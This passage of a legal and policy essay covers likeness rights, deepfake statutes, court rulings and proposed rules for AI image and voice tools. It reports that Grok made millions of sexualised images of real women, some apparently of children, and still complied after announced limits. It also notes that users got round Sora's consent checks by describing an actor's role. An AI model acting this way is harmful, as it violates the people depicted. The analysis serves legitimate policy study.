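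*Midler* protects only widely known voices, which is too narrow a standard for an assistant. Few people would recognise Dr Haldane's voice, but her receptionist would, and might act on a message that used a clone of it. An assistant can treat "a low, slightly hoarse voice" as a description that could fit many people, and "make it sound exactly like her" as a request for a particular person's voice.

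### The transformative-use test

In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), the California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects artwork depicting a celebrity if it adds enough new expression to become more than a likeness. Gary Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges, a comedy act, in charcoal and sold the drawing on prints and T-shirts. The court found that his drawing did not add enough new expression, and he had to hand over $75,000 in profits.

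Suppose a user has an assistant draw a famous singer for T-shirts to sell at a market. A court applying the test would work through roughly these steps:

1. It would check whether the picture advertises something else. If the singer's face is there to sell headphones, the test is unlikely to help the user.
2. It would separate the likeness from whatever the user has added. A charcoal portrait on a plain background is a likeness and little else. If the singer is a lighthouse keeper warning ships off a reef of her own unsold albums, her likeness is raw material for a joke.
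3. It would ask how much is new, and ignore how good it is. The judges accepted that Saderup was a skilled artist. Adding "as a stained-glass window" to a prompt changes the surface of the picture but usually little else.
4. In a close case, it would ask why people buy the shirt. If any decent portrait of the singer would sell as well, the value comes mostly from her fame.

In later cases, a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains passed the test in 2003, but a video game that showed college football players playing their sport failed it in 2013.

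The transformative-use test has a clear weakness, since the judges in *Comedy III* said that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of celebrities would pass, and many of those are photographs with the colours changed. It also measures the wrong thing for deepfakes. A realistic fake video of Senator Haldane confessing to bribery is full of new expression because she never said any of it, which is also why it does harm. An assistant does better to ask first whether someone could mistake the result for a real recording than to ask how much the user has added. The test is still useful for merchandise.

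### Why politicians have less control

The right of publicity mostly does not cover news, commentary and parody, because they are about the person, whereas an advertisement uses the person to sell something else. Without that limit, biographers and cartoonists would need their subjects' permission. The court that dismissed Olivia de Havilland's other claims over *Feud* also rejected her publicity claim, because filmmakers do not need to buy the rights to a real person's life.

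Almost every picture of a politician comments on public affairs in some way, so these exceptions cover a much larger share of the images people make of senators than of those advertisers make of film stars. California's statute also exempts uses in connection with "any political campaign". Senator Haldane could still object to an advertisement, but she has no good publicity claim over a cartoon or a hostile leaflet.

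Merchandise is harder to classify. In 2004 Arnold Schwarzenegger's company sued the makers of a bobblehead doll that showed him, then governor of California, wearing a suit and carrying an assault rifle. The makers called it political satire. The case settled after they agreed to remove the gun, so no court decided whether they were right. An assistant should help a user design such a doll, because a governor's image is part of an argument about how he governs, even on merchandise sold for $20.

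The same limits make the right of publicity a weak remedy for political deepfakes, because someone who posts a fake video of the senator resigning isn't selling anything. Several states have written separate statutes for election deepfakes.

### Who holds the right after death

Defamation law doesn't protect the dead, so the right of publicity is often the only claim heirs have. How long it lasts depends on where the person lived. It lasts 70 years after death in California and 40 in New York. In Tennessee it lasts ten years, then continues for as long as the heirs keep using it. Marilyn Monroe's heirs lost a federal appeal in 2012 because her estate had long maintained that she was a New York resident when she died in 1962, and New York then gave the dead no such right.

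Heirs who hold a dead person's publicity right do not necessarily share that person's wishes. Georgia's Supreme Court recognised a publicity right that survives death in 1982, in a case about plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr., and held that his heirs could object even though he had never sold his image while alive. His estate has since licensed his image. A 2018 Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks used one of his sermons with the estate's approval, although King had warned in the same sermon against overspending on cars.

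### The newer replica laws

| Law | Who is bound | Main exceptions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | People who knowingly publish an unauthorised voice or likeness, and makers of tools mainly for producing them | News, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses, as far as the First Amendment protects them | In force since July 2024 |
| California | For the living, advertisers, sellers and employers who contract for replicas. For dead celebrities, anyone who produces or distributes a replica in a film, show or recording | News, commentary, satire, parody, and documentary or biographical portrayals | In force; replica rules since January 2025 |
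| New York | For the living, businesses that use a person's identity for advertising or trade. For dead performers, those who use replicas of them in entertainment | News, commentary, satire and parody | In force; amended in December 2025 |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | People who knowingly make an unauthorised replica public, platforms that have received notice, and makers of dedicated replica tools | News, documentary, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses, but not if sexually explicit | A bill; blocked on the Senate floor in September 2026 |
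| Denmark | People who share a realistic imitation without consent, and platforms that host it | Satire, parody and social criticism, unless it is dangerous misinformation | A bill, introduced in October 2026 |

California and New York also generally refuse to enforce a contract clause that lets an employer use a performer's replica instead of hiring them if the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had no lawyer or union. A ticked box in an app's terms of use is similarly poor evidence of consent, because the user rarely knows what they have agreed to.

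The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would create a national right over "highly realistic" representations of a person, which would not cover cartoons. Eight Democrats and eight Republicans sponsored it, including Marsha Blackburn, about whom Google's Gemma generated a false rape accusation. A living adult could license their replica for at most ten years at a time. A child's licence could last at most five years, would need court approval, and would end at 18. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs who kept using it publicly could renew it in five-year steps up to a maximum of 70 years. Biographical films could include replicas of real people unless viewers would wrongly think the footage was authentic.

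The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, according to *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026). On September 30, Senator Blackburn tried to pass it in the full Senate, but Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, single-handedly blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If the bill passes, it would override future state laws on digital replicas, as Blackburn's office explains in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*.

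The strongest objections concern removal. A platform that received a valid notice would have to take the replica down, and sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the replica's digital fingerprint. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, argues for the EFF that this would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. The sponsors' answer is a counter-notice, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains would let the person who posted the material say, for example, that it was a parody. The platform would then restore it if the complainant did not sue within 14 days. Anyone who knowingly filed a false counter-notice would face a penalty of at least $25,000.

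That procedure is fair for a song but too slow for politics. If Senator Haldane's lawyers had a satirical video removed ten days before an election, it would come back after the vote. Someone who made the video for fun might also decide not to risk a $25,000 penalty, even with a good parody defence.

### Denmark's likeness right

Denmark would put the new right in its copyright law. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026) describes two protections in the draft. One protects anyone's appearance and voice from realistic imitations published without consent, and the other protects performers from realistic imitations of their performances. A July 2025 draft published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, would protect performers until 50 years after their death. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026) notes that Europeans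 are still debating whether copyright is the right legal framework, or whether they need new rights at all.

The government had planned for the law to take effect in July 2026, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on October 8. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes it will take effect at the new year. Stampe said someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found this deeply intrusive even if the clip said "satire" at the end. She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a politician whose likeness appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland.

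Satire would remain legal under the Danish bill, and courts would decide what counts as satire. But Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) says that satire and political criticism would lose their protection if they amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered others. Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected to this wording in the earlier draft because Danish law has no clear definition of misinformation. Justitia feared that people would be unsure which satire was allowed, according to Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a parliamentary question to the minister.

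Justitia has a good point, although a wrong guess would have milder consequences in Denmark than in some other countries. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's account of the earlier proposal, says that victims would have to sue for compensation or removal and that the copyright act's criminal penalties would not apply. In France, sharing an AI-generated imitation of someone without their consent is a crime unless the imitation is obviously artificial or disclosed as such. The French rule is easier for an assistant to follow, because a company can add a label but can't predict what a Danish judge will call misinformation.

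### Whether the toolmaker is liable

A company that sells someone's voice as its own product is the easiest defendant, because it can't blame a user for choosing the voice. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, recorded scripts for anonymous buyers on a freelance website, who said the recordings were for research or internal tests. They later found that Lovo, an AI company, was selling clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their copyright and trademark claims but let them sue under the state's publicity statute.

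A company is harder to hold liable when the user chooses the person. Tennessee's law covers a tool only if the tool's main purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses. The NO FAKES Act would cover a tool only if it were designed mainly for unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", had little other commercial use, or were marketed for that purpose. The bill would also shield other toolmakers from liability for the replicas their users publish. A company that ran a website called "Senator Haldane Voice Generator" would be liable, but a company whose general assistant cloned her voice on request probably would not.

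This line resembles the one courts drew for video recorders, and there are good reasons for it. A general image tool has countless lawful uses, and a company that had to pay for every misuse might stop offering images of people. But an AI company has far more control than the maker of a video recorder, because it can check each request before fulfilling it and decline with almost no effort. An assistant should therefore refuse to clone a person's voice without their consent, even where the law would hold only the user responsible.

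American companies might also raise Section 230 as a defence. The statute has an exception for intellectual property, and appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers a state's right of publicity. In 2021 one court ruled that it does, and let a Philadelphia newsreader sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. As with invented text, the defence is weak anyway if the company's own model made the picture.

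### What happened with Sora 2

OpenAI released its Sora 2 video model on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing the videos. A living person who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of their face and voice, and read out numbers to show they were really there. They then chose who could use the resulting "cameo", from themselves alone to everyone on the app. They could see every video made with it, including other people's unpublished drafts, and could withdraw permission later.

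OpenAI did not require consent for historical figures. Within days, users were sharing clips of Robin Williams, and his daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending them to her. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice made the same request about videos of her father. Some videos showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. At first, OpenAI accepted objections from representatives of the "recently deceased". On October 16, it suspended depictions of King at his estate's request and said other estates could opt out too. It said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately have control.

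The protection for living people also had gaps. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that Sora was generating his face and voice although he had never opted in. On October 20 he, OpenAI and the actors' union announced stronger safeguards, and OpenAI repeated its support for the NO FAKES Act. A consent rule depends on detecting whose face a user is asking for, and users can get around a check on names by describing an actor's most famous role.

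OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. It closed the app in April and said developers would lose access in September. The company had worked out a careful way for living people to consent to the use of their likeness, but it never found a good rule for depicting people who had died.

### Opt-in, opt-out or case by case

Requiring people to opt in suits private people. Dr Haldane, a dentist, is protected even if she doesn't know the video tool exists. This restricts other users very little, since few people have a good reason to make a realistic video of a dentist without asking her. The company has to check that the person giving consent is the person depicted, because otherwise a stalker could upload her photographs and click "I agree". Consent should also be limited to particular uses, so that agreeing to appear in her practice's holiday greeting doesn't count as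 agreeing to endorse a toothpaste.

An **opt-out** rule lets people make more things, but it protects only those who know about it. If 40 companies offer image tools, Dr Haldane has to find and fill in 40 forms, probably sending each company a photograph to match against, and repeat this for each new tool. The senator's staff can do this in an afternoon, so the rule gives the most protection to the people with the weakest claim to it. Sora's rule for estates had the same problem, because King's estate was well organised but most dead people have nobody to submit a request for them.

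An assistant can decide **case by case**, based on the purpose and likely effect of each request. Only this approach lets it help a museum reconstruct Martin Luther King Jr.'s voice but refuse to show him making monkey noises. It is also the least predictable approach, and some users will lie about their purpose.

An assistant needs all three, for different material. It should produce realistic video or cloned speech of a living person, including the senator, only if that person has opted in, because people can share what looks like a real recording of her outside the chat, without its context. The drawback is that a satirist can't have her deliver a deadpan speech in her own voice, and will have to use a caricature or an obvious impression. For still images of politicians, an opt-out like OpenAI's is enough, provided that it doesn't cover cartoons.

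The company should judge uses of a dead person's face, voice or name case by case, and treat an estate's objection as evidence but not as a veto. A labelled video of Martin Luther King Jr. reading from his letter from Birmingham jail can help a history class, even if his estate charges for the use of his image. A realistic video of him endorsing a living candidate attributes to him a statement he never made and can't disown. If the dead person wasn't a public figure, the assistant should ask for the close family's consent for at least several decades after the death.

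### Sexual images

An AI assistant should refuse to make sexual images of real people, without the weighing that other uses of a likeness require. In late December 2025, users of X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

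X first limited image generation in those replies to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it complied with 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they had often told it that the person pictured did not consent. Testing is therefore needed to check whether a model follows a rule its company has announced.

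Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January, alleging that Grok was a public nuisance and unreasonably dangerous as designed. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any case there. Another woman filed a class action that month, and in March three teenagers from Tennessee alleged that someone had used xAI's technology to turn ordinary photographs of them into sexual images. The design argument is strong because xAI could have designed Grok to decline requests for such images, as other large companies' assistants generally did. Most victims never accepted xAI's terms of service, so xAI can't rely on those terms to decide where they sue.

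The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the act doesn't punish making the images, and victims have to find an image before they can request its removal. For adult victims, the crime also excludes material that is a matter of public concern, an exception a defendant might try to invoke if the victim was a senator.

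The European Union has gone further by regulating the tools. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems for making sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safeguards against such use, so it applies to a general assistant without them, even one with many innocent functions. This is a better rule for toolmakers than the one in the NO FAKES Act, at least for this kind of image, because the safeguards take little effort to add and block little of value.

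An assistant should never make a realistic nude or sexual image of any real, identifiable person. The arguments for exposing politicians to ridicule don't apply, because a fake nude of Senator Haldane gives voters no information about her votes. The NO FAKES Act similarly withdraws its exceptions for news and parody when a replica is sexually explicit. The ban need not cover every image that shows bare skin. An assistant can still draw a cartoon of the senator as the emperor with no clothes, with a budget report covering her body.

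The ban should apply even if the user says that the person has agreed. Under EU law, legality depends on consent, but a general assistant can't tell whether a user with someone's photograph is a willing partner or a resentful ex. The ban will stop some adults from making lawful pictures of themselves, but they can use a specialised service that verifies their identity.

Unlike a name block, this ban depends on what the picture shows. A filter on "Ruth Haldane" would not protect a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads without a name, as happened to most of Grok's victims. The company also doesn't need to keep a list of protected people or decide who is public. The assistant can still talk about the person. If a fake nude of the senator circulates, it can tell voters that the image is fake and help her office write the removal request that starts the 48-hour deadline.

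## Election deepfake statutes

The right of publicity gives Senator Haldane little help against a political deepfake, and a defamation suit could take years. Many American states have therefore passed laws against deepfakes in elections, starting with Texas in 2019. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supports such laws, counted 28 states with them in 2025, and the number has probably risen a little since. Federal judges have ruled against at least four of these laws, including two in California.

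### What a typical statute contains

Suppose three weeks before the school-board election, somebody posts a realistic video in which Glenn Obermark promises to close the school library, something he never said. Whether a state's law covers the video depends on several choices its legislators made.

State election deepfake statutes differ in which media they cover. Texas covers only video, so its law doesn't apply to a cloned voice on the telephone. Minnesota also covers photographs and sound. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025), known as SB 25, also covers AI-written text, so an invented quotation in a leaflet might count.

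Most of the laws also apply only if a reasonable person would believe that Obermark really said it. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone actually believed it. The laws also require a particular state of mind. In Minnesota, a person who shares the video breaks the law only if they know or have reason to know that it is fake, and intend to injure a candidate or influence the election. Almost everyone who posts about a campaign wants to influence it, so the knowledge requirement protects ordinary users more than the intent requirement does.

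The period covered before an election ranges from 30 days in Texas to about nine months in Hawaii, where the law applied from the start of February in every even-numbered year. Some states ban deepfake videos outright, while others allow them with a label. Montana's label must state that AI has significantly edited the video and that the video "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". In a radio advertisement, the label must last at least eight seconds, which is more than a quarter of a 30-second spot.

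Most states exempt news reports about a deepfake. They differ more on satire and on who has to comply. Texas punishes a person who makes a deepfake video and has it published, Minnesota punishes anyone who spreads it, and Montana punishes campaigns and groups that pay for it. Hawaii expressly exempted the developers of the technology. A company whose assistant made the Obermark video would therefore face little risk under most of these laws, although its user might be liable. But legislators can also regulate toolmakers. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), Minnesota can now fine companies whose technology enables people to make fake nudes of real people.

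| | California AB 2655 | California AB 2839 | Minnesota 609.771 | Texas (2019) | Montana SB 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Platforms with at least a million users | Distributors | Anyone who spreads the deepfake | Makers who also have it published | Campaigns and groups that pay for or sponsor it |
| Media | Audio and visual | Audio and visual | Video, sound, images and similar | Video | Images, video, audio and text |
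| State of mind | Knowing or reckless | Knowing or reckless | Knows or should know it is fake; intends to injure a candidate or influence the result | Intends to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knew or should have known; intends to injure a reputation or deceive voters |
| Main period | 120 days before an election | 120 days before an election | 90 days before an election or nominating convention, and during absentee voting | 30 days before an election | 60 days before voting starts |
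| Label or ban | Removal of the worst content, labels on other content | Ban, with labels for satire and for candidates' fakes of themselves | Ban | Ban | Label |
| Satire | Exempt | Exempt only with a label | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt |
| Who can enforce it | Candidates, officials and prosecutors | Officials, candidates and any recipient | Prosecutors; injured candidates and people depicted can seek an injunction | Prosecutors | Candidates, their parties, the state regulator and prosecutors |
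| Position in late 2026 | Struck down under Section 230 | Held unconstitutional; the order protects the plaintiffs | In force | In force | In force, except against the two plaintiffs |

### Why the Constitution protects some lies

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a water board member in southern California, introduced himself at a meeting as a retired marine who had won the Medal of Honor. He had never served. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military decorations. The Supreme Court struck the act down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

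Four justices held that free speech protection has no general exception for false statements. Governments may punish them within a few old and narrow categories, such as defamation and fraud, which normally involve a victim and a harm. The four also thought the government had a less restrictive remedy, which was to publish a database of medal winners that anyone could check. Justices Breyer and Kagan agreed with the result but used a less demanding test. Breyer thought political lies were especially difficult to regulate, because they are more likely to change what people do, but prosecuting them is also more dangerous when the prosecutor may belong to the other party.

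A second case applied this reasoning to election lies. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned billboards accusing Steve Driehaus, an Ohio congressman, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He had voted for the Affordable Care Act and said the accusation was false. He complained to the state elections commission under an Ohio law against knowingly or recklessly making false statements about candidates, and the billboard company refused to run the advertisements.

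The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the Ohio law in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016). It applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The judges accepted that honest elections are a compelling interest, but the commission had no good way to screen out frivolous complaints and might not decide a case until after the vote. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and companies that merely carried someone else's message, as the billboard owner would have done. A deepfake statute can have all of these faults.

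### The Harris parody and the California rulings

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts online as Mr Reagan, released a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her a diversity hire. He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without the label. Governor Newsom demanded a law against such videos (The Washington Times, 2024), and that September he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued, and X, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and others later brought their own challenges.

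In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished deceptive content likely to harm a candidate but not content likely to help one. For example, the law could have allowed a lawsuit over a fake video of Senator Haldane kicking a dog, but not over a fake video of her rescuing one.

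California argued that AB 2839 was close to defamation and fraud. Mendez disagreed, because the law required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and counted damage to a candidate's "electoral prospects" as harm. Defamation law also lets only the injured person sue, but AB 2839 let any recipient sue, so an opponent's supporters could have sued over a joke they received.

The exemption for satire didn't save the law, because it applied only to satire with an official disclaimer. In many videos the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might lose her some votes and win her others, so nobody could know in advance whether it was illegal. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris parody broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

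Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, but he thought California had narrower options. It could forbid false statements about when, where and how to vote, limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered actual harm, fund public education, or rely on fact-checking. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast and that people remember them, but Mendez found no substantial evidence that these options would fail.

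The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2655 for a different reason, holding that it was overridden by Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Judge Mendez did not decide the free-speech question, Legal Newsline reports. His ruling would therefore be little help to an AI company whose own model made the deepfake.

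California did not appeal the 2024 preliminary order against AB 2839, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. A separate California law that requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements remained law after that order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). A California campaign that uses an AI assistant to make an advertisement may therefore still need to label it.

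### The same video in Minnesota

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's post. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the appeals court's decision of February 9, 2026. The court held that Kohls had no standing to sue, because Minnesota defines a deepfake as something a reasonable person would believe, and nobody could reasonably believe a video labelled as parody. Franson had standing, since her unlabelled post arguably broke the law. But she had waited 16 months to sue and did not adequately explain why, so the court refused to block the law while her case continued.

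The court treated the original and the repost of the same video differently, which makes sense under a test based on what viewers would believe. A label in a caption achieves little once others repost the video without it. People reposted Kohls's video more than 240,000 times, and neither Musk nor Franson told readers that it was a parody.

The judges did not decide whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. In March, Kohls and Franson asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. The trial judge had earlier excluded a declaration by the state's misinformation expert, a Stanford professor who had used ChatGPT to help write it. The declaration cited articles that did not exist.

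X sued separately. Internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains that the court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that this argument failed for lack of standing, because Judge Laura Provinzino found no evidence that X had ever spread deepfakes in order to influence an election. X had described itself as largely uninvolved in what its users post. An AI company could say the same, since it usually doesn't care which candidate wins. A law that depends on political intent will therefore rarely apply to the company whose tool made the deepfake.

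### Hawaii's nine-month rule

In *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently barred the state from enforcing its election deepfake restrictions. She ruled on January 30, three days before the restrictions were due to resume for the election year. The plaintiffs were The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a local woman with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post an AI image of President Trump endorsing Josh Green, the state's Democratic governor, and another of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels".

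Hawaii's law avoided one of California's mistakes by covering flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. Park still found that it regulated speech by its subject and favoured some speakers over others. She added that enforcement would probably be one-sided, because candidates don't sue over fakes that help them. The state's lawyer conceded that the law could apply to a private message that only one person saw.

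Park relied heavily on alternatives to the statute. Both sides' experts agreed that teaching people about digital media would help, and the state's main objection was that it would cost more. She also noted that Hawaii already punishes knowingly false information about when and where to vote, or about a candidate's withdrawal. The state's lawyers introduced no evidence that existing laws were inadequate.

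### Pride flags and a gas pump in Montana

Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator in Montana, runs a political committee called Accountability in State Government. In 2026 it sent mailers attacking lawmakers running in Republican primaries. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), written by his lawyers, some of the mailers' AI-altered photographs showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins to symbolise bills they had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, a comment on a fuel-tax vote.

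Three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator, who opened an investigation, and Bartel sued. Janet Ellis, the senator who sponsored SB 25, defended it in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*: "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure." Shortly before the August hearing, the regulator said the complaints should be dismissed because the mailers were satire, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. The primary was long over by then, and the Sixth Circuit had warned about this kind of delay in *Driehaus*.

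Judge Susan Watters nevertheless ruled on September 16, 2026, that Montana's deepfake law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was probably not narrow enough, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The viewpoint problem comes from the law's definition of a deepfake, which singles out content made to injure a candidate's reputation. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes it as a law about negative advertisements.

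The state had a partial answer to the viewpoint argument, because SB 25's definition also covers content meant to "otherwise deceive a voter", which could include a flattering fake. But under the definition's wording, hostility to a candidate is still a separate ground for regulation. The viewpoint argument would have been much weaker if SB 25 had mentioned only deception.

Watters protected only Bartel and his committee. She relied on *Trump v. CASA*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2025 that federal judges generally may not block a government policy for people outside the lawsuit. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the two could go ahead with their general-election advertisements. Anyone else in Montana who asks an assistant for a similar mailer could still face a complaint. Mendez's order in California likewise protects only the named plaintiffs,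 so an assistant shouldn't tell users that a court has "struck down" a law without saying whom the order protects.

The mailers also show why a company shouldn't have one rule for every altered photograph. An assistant should make the picture of money coming out of a gas pump, because nobody would think it was real. It should decline to make the one of a legislator wearing a pronoun pin. A legislator might wear one, and Republican primary voters who believed the photograph could change their votes. The assistant could offer a drawing instead, or a leaflet that lists the votes Bartel objected to.

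### The states' best argument

*Driehaus* concerned how to describe a vote on a complicated health law, a question officials should not settle. Whether Senator Haldane spoke certain words is much simpler to determine. A realistic fake recording also resembles forged evidence more than argument, and the law has long punished people who forge documents or impersonate officials.

The argument is stronger when there is little time to correct a deepfake before people vote. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary, thousands of the state's Democrats received a call in which a fake Joe Biden told them to save their votes for November. A correction could not have reached all of them in time. California's legislators cited these calls, and even Mendez treated them as a real example of the danger.

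The argument holds only for realistic fakes that a speaker passes off as real. It doesn't justify letting every recipient sue, requiring a label that fills the screen, or covering only the fakes that hurt candidates. It is also weaker for the Biden calls than it seems, because governments already had other laws to use. Federal regulators fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state charges.

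### Whether deepfakes and labels change beliefs

Experiments suggest that political deepfakes deceive a fair number of people, but not many more than ordinary lies do. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested 5,750 Americans with fake scandals about politicians, mainly Elizabeth Warren. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed the scandal, but audio and plain text were about as convincing. The plaintiffs' expert in the Hawaii case likewise said that written misinformation can be convincing and spread quickly.

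Deepfakes may create uncertainty more often than false belief. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a video in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump. About 16% believed he had said it, and another third weren't sure. About 36% of those who saw a clip without the explanation at the end were unsure, compared with about 28% of those who saw the whole video. People who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

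Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a deepfake of a Christian Democratic politician joking about the crucifixion. Those who saw it liked him less afterwards, but their opinion of his party hardly changed.

These studies measured attitudes shortly after one viewing, and none measured votes. They may understate the risk, because their videos were much cruder than what people can now make in minutes. But many political deepfakes aren't meant to deceive anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in half of them.

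Labels help less than legislators assume. Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on posts shown to more than 7,500 Americans, and every label reduced belief in the posts' claims. But a viewer can know that a video is fake and still be influenced by it. Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, each with about 175 to 275 people, in which participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some had read a specific warning that the video was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

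Labels can also hurt honest campaigns. Researchers at New York University showed about 1,000 people invented campaign advertisements, some with the AI labels that state laws require. The labels made viewers think less of the candidate behind the advertisement, even when the use of AI was harmless. A campaign that labels a tidied-up background may therefore hurt its own candidate, while an anonymous account that posts a fake confession without a label avoids this effect.

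### Europe's duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is much broader than the American statutes and much milder. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to realistic fakes of people, places and events at any time of year, whether or not they concern an election. Makers of AI systems must mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form, though some systems already on the market have extra time to comply. Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial, whether it flatters or harms a candidate, but the article does not ban the deepfake itself.

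For an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, the user must still disclose artificial content, but need only say that it exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A line in the closing credits might be enough for a comedy programme. This avoids California's problem, where the disclaimer covers the joke, but a ten-second clip of the programme won't include the credits.

The duty to tell viewers has a large gap, because it doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A party's advertising agency has to disclose its deepfake of a rival, but a voter who makes one for fun may not have to. The mark that the toolmaker adds is more useful because it covers both, though a user can get a copy without it just by filming the screen with a phone.

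An American court would probably apply strict scrutiny to a rule like the one for satirists, as Mendez did in California. But the First Amendment restricts governments, so a company can adopt Article 50's approach everywhere. It can mark every realistic image, video and recording its assistant makes, and put a visible label on those of real people.

### Norms that don't depend on the statutes

The American statutes may change or be struck down before the next election, so an assistant's rules should rest on what a recording would make a stranger believe, which court rulings don't affect. Under the rule from the last section, the assistant makes realistic video or cloned speech of a living person only if that person has opted in, which already covers most of the problem. This rule forbids more than the Constitution allows states to forbid, and it would stop an assistant from making the Harris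 parody with a convincing copy of her voice. But a company's refusal, unlike a statute, doesn't expose satirists to a fine or prison.

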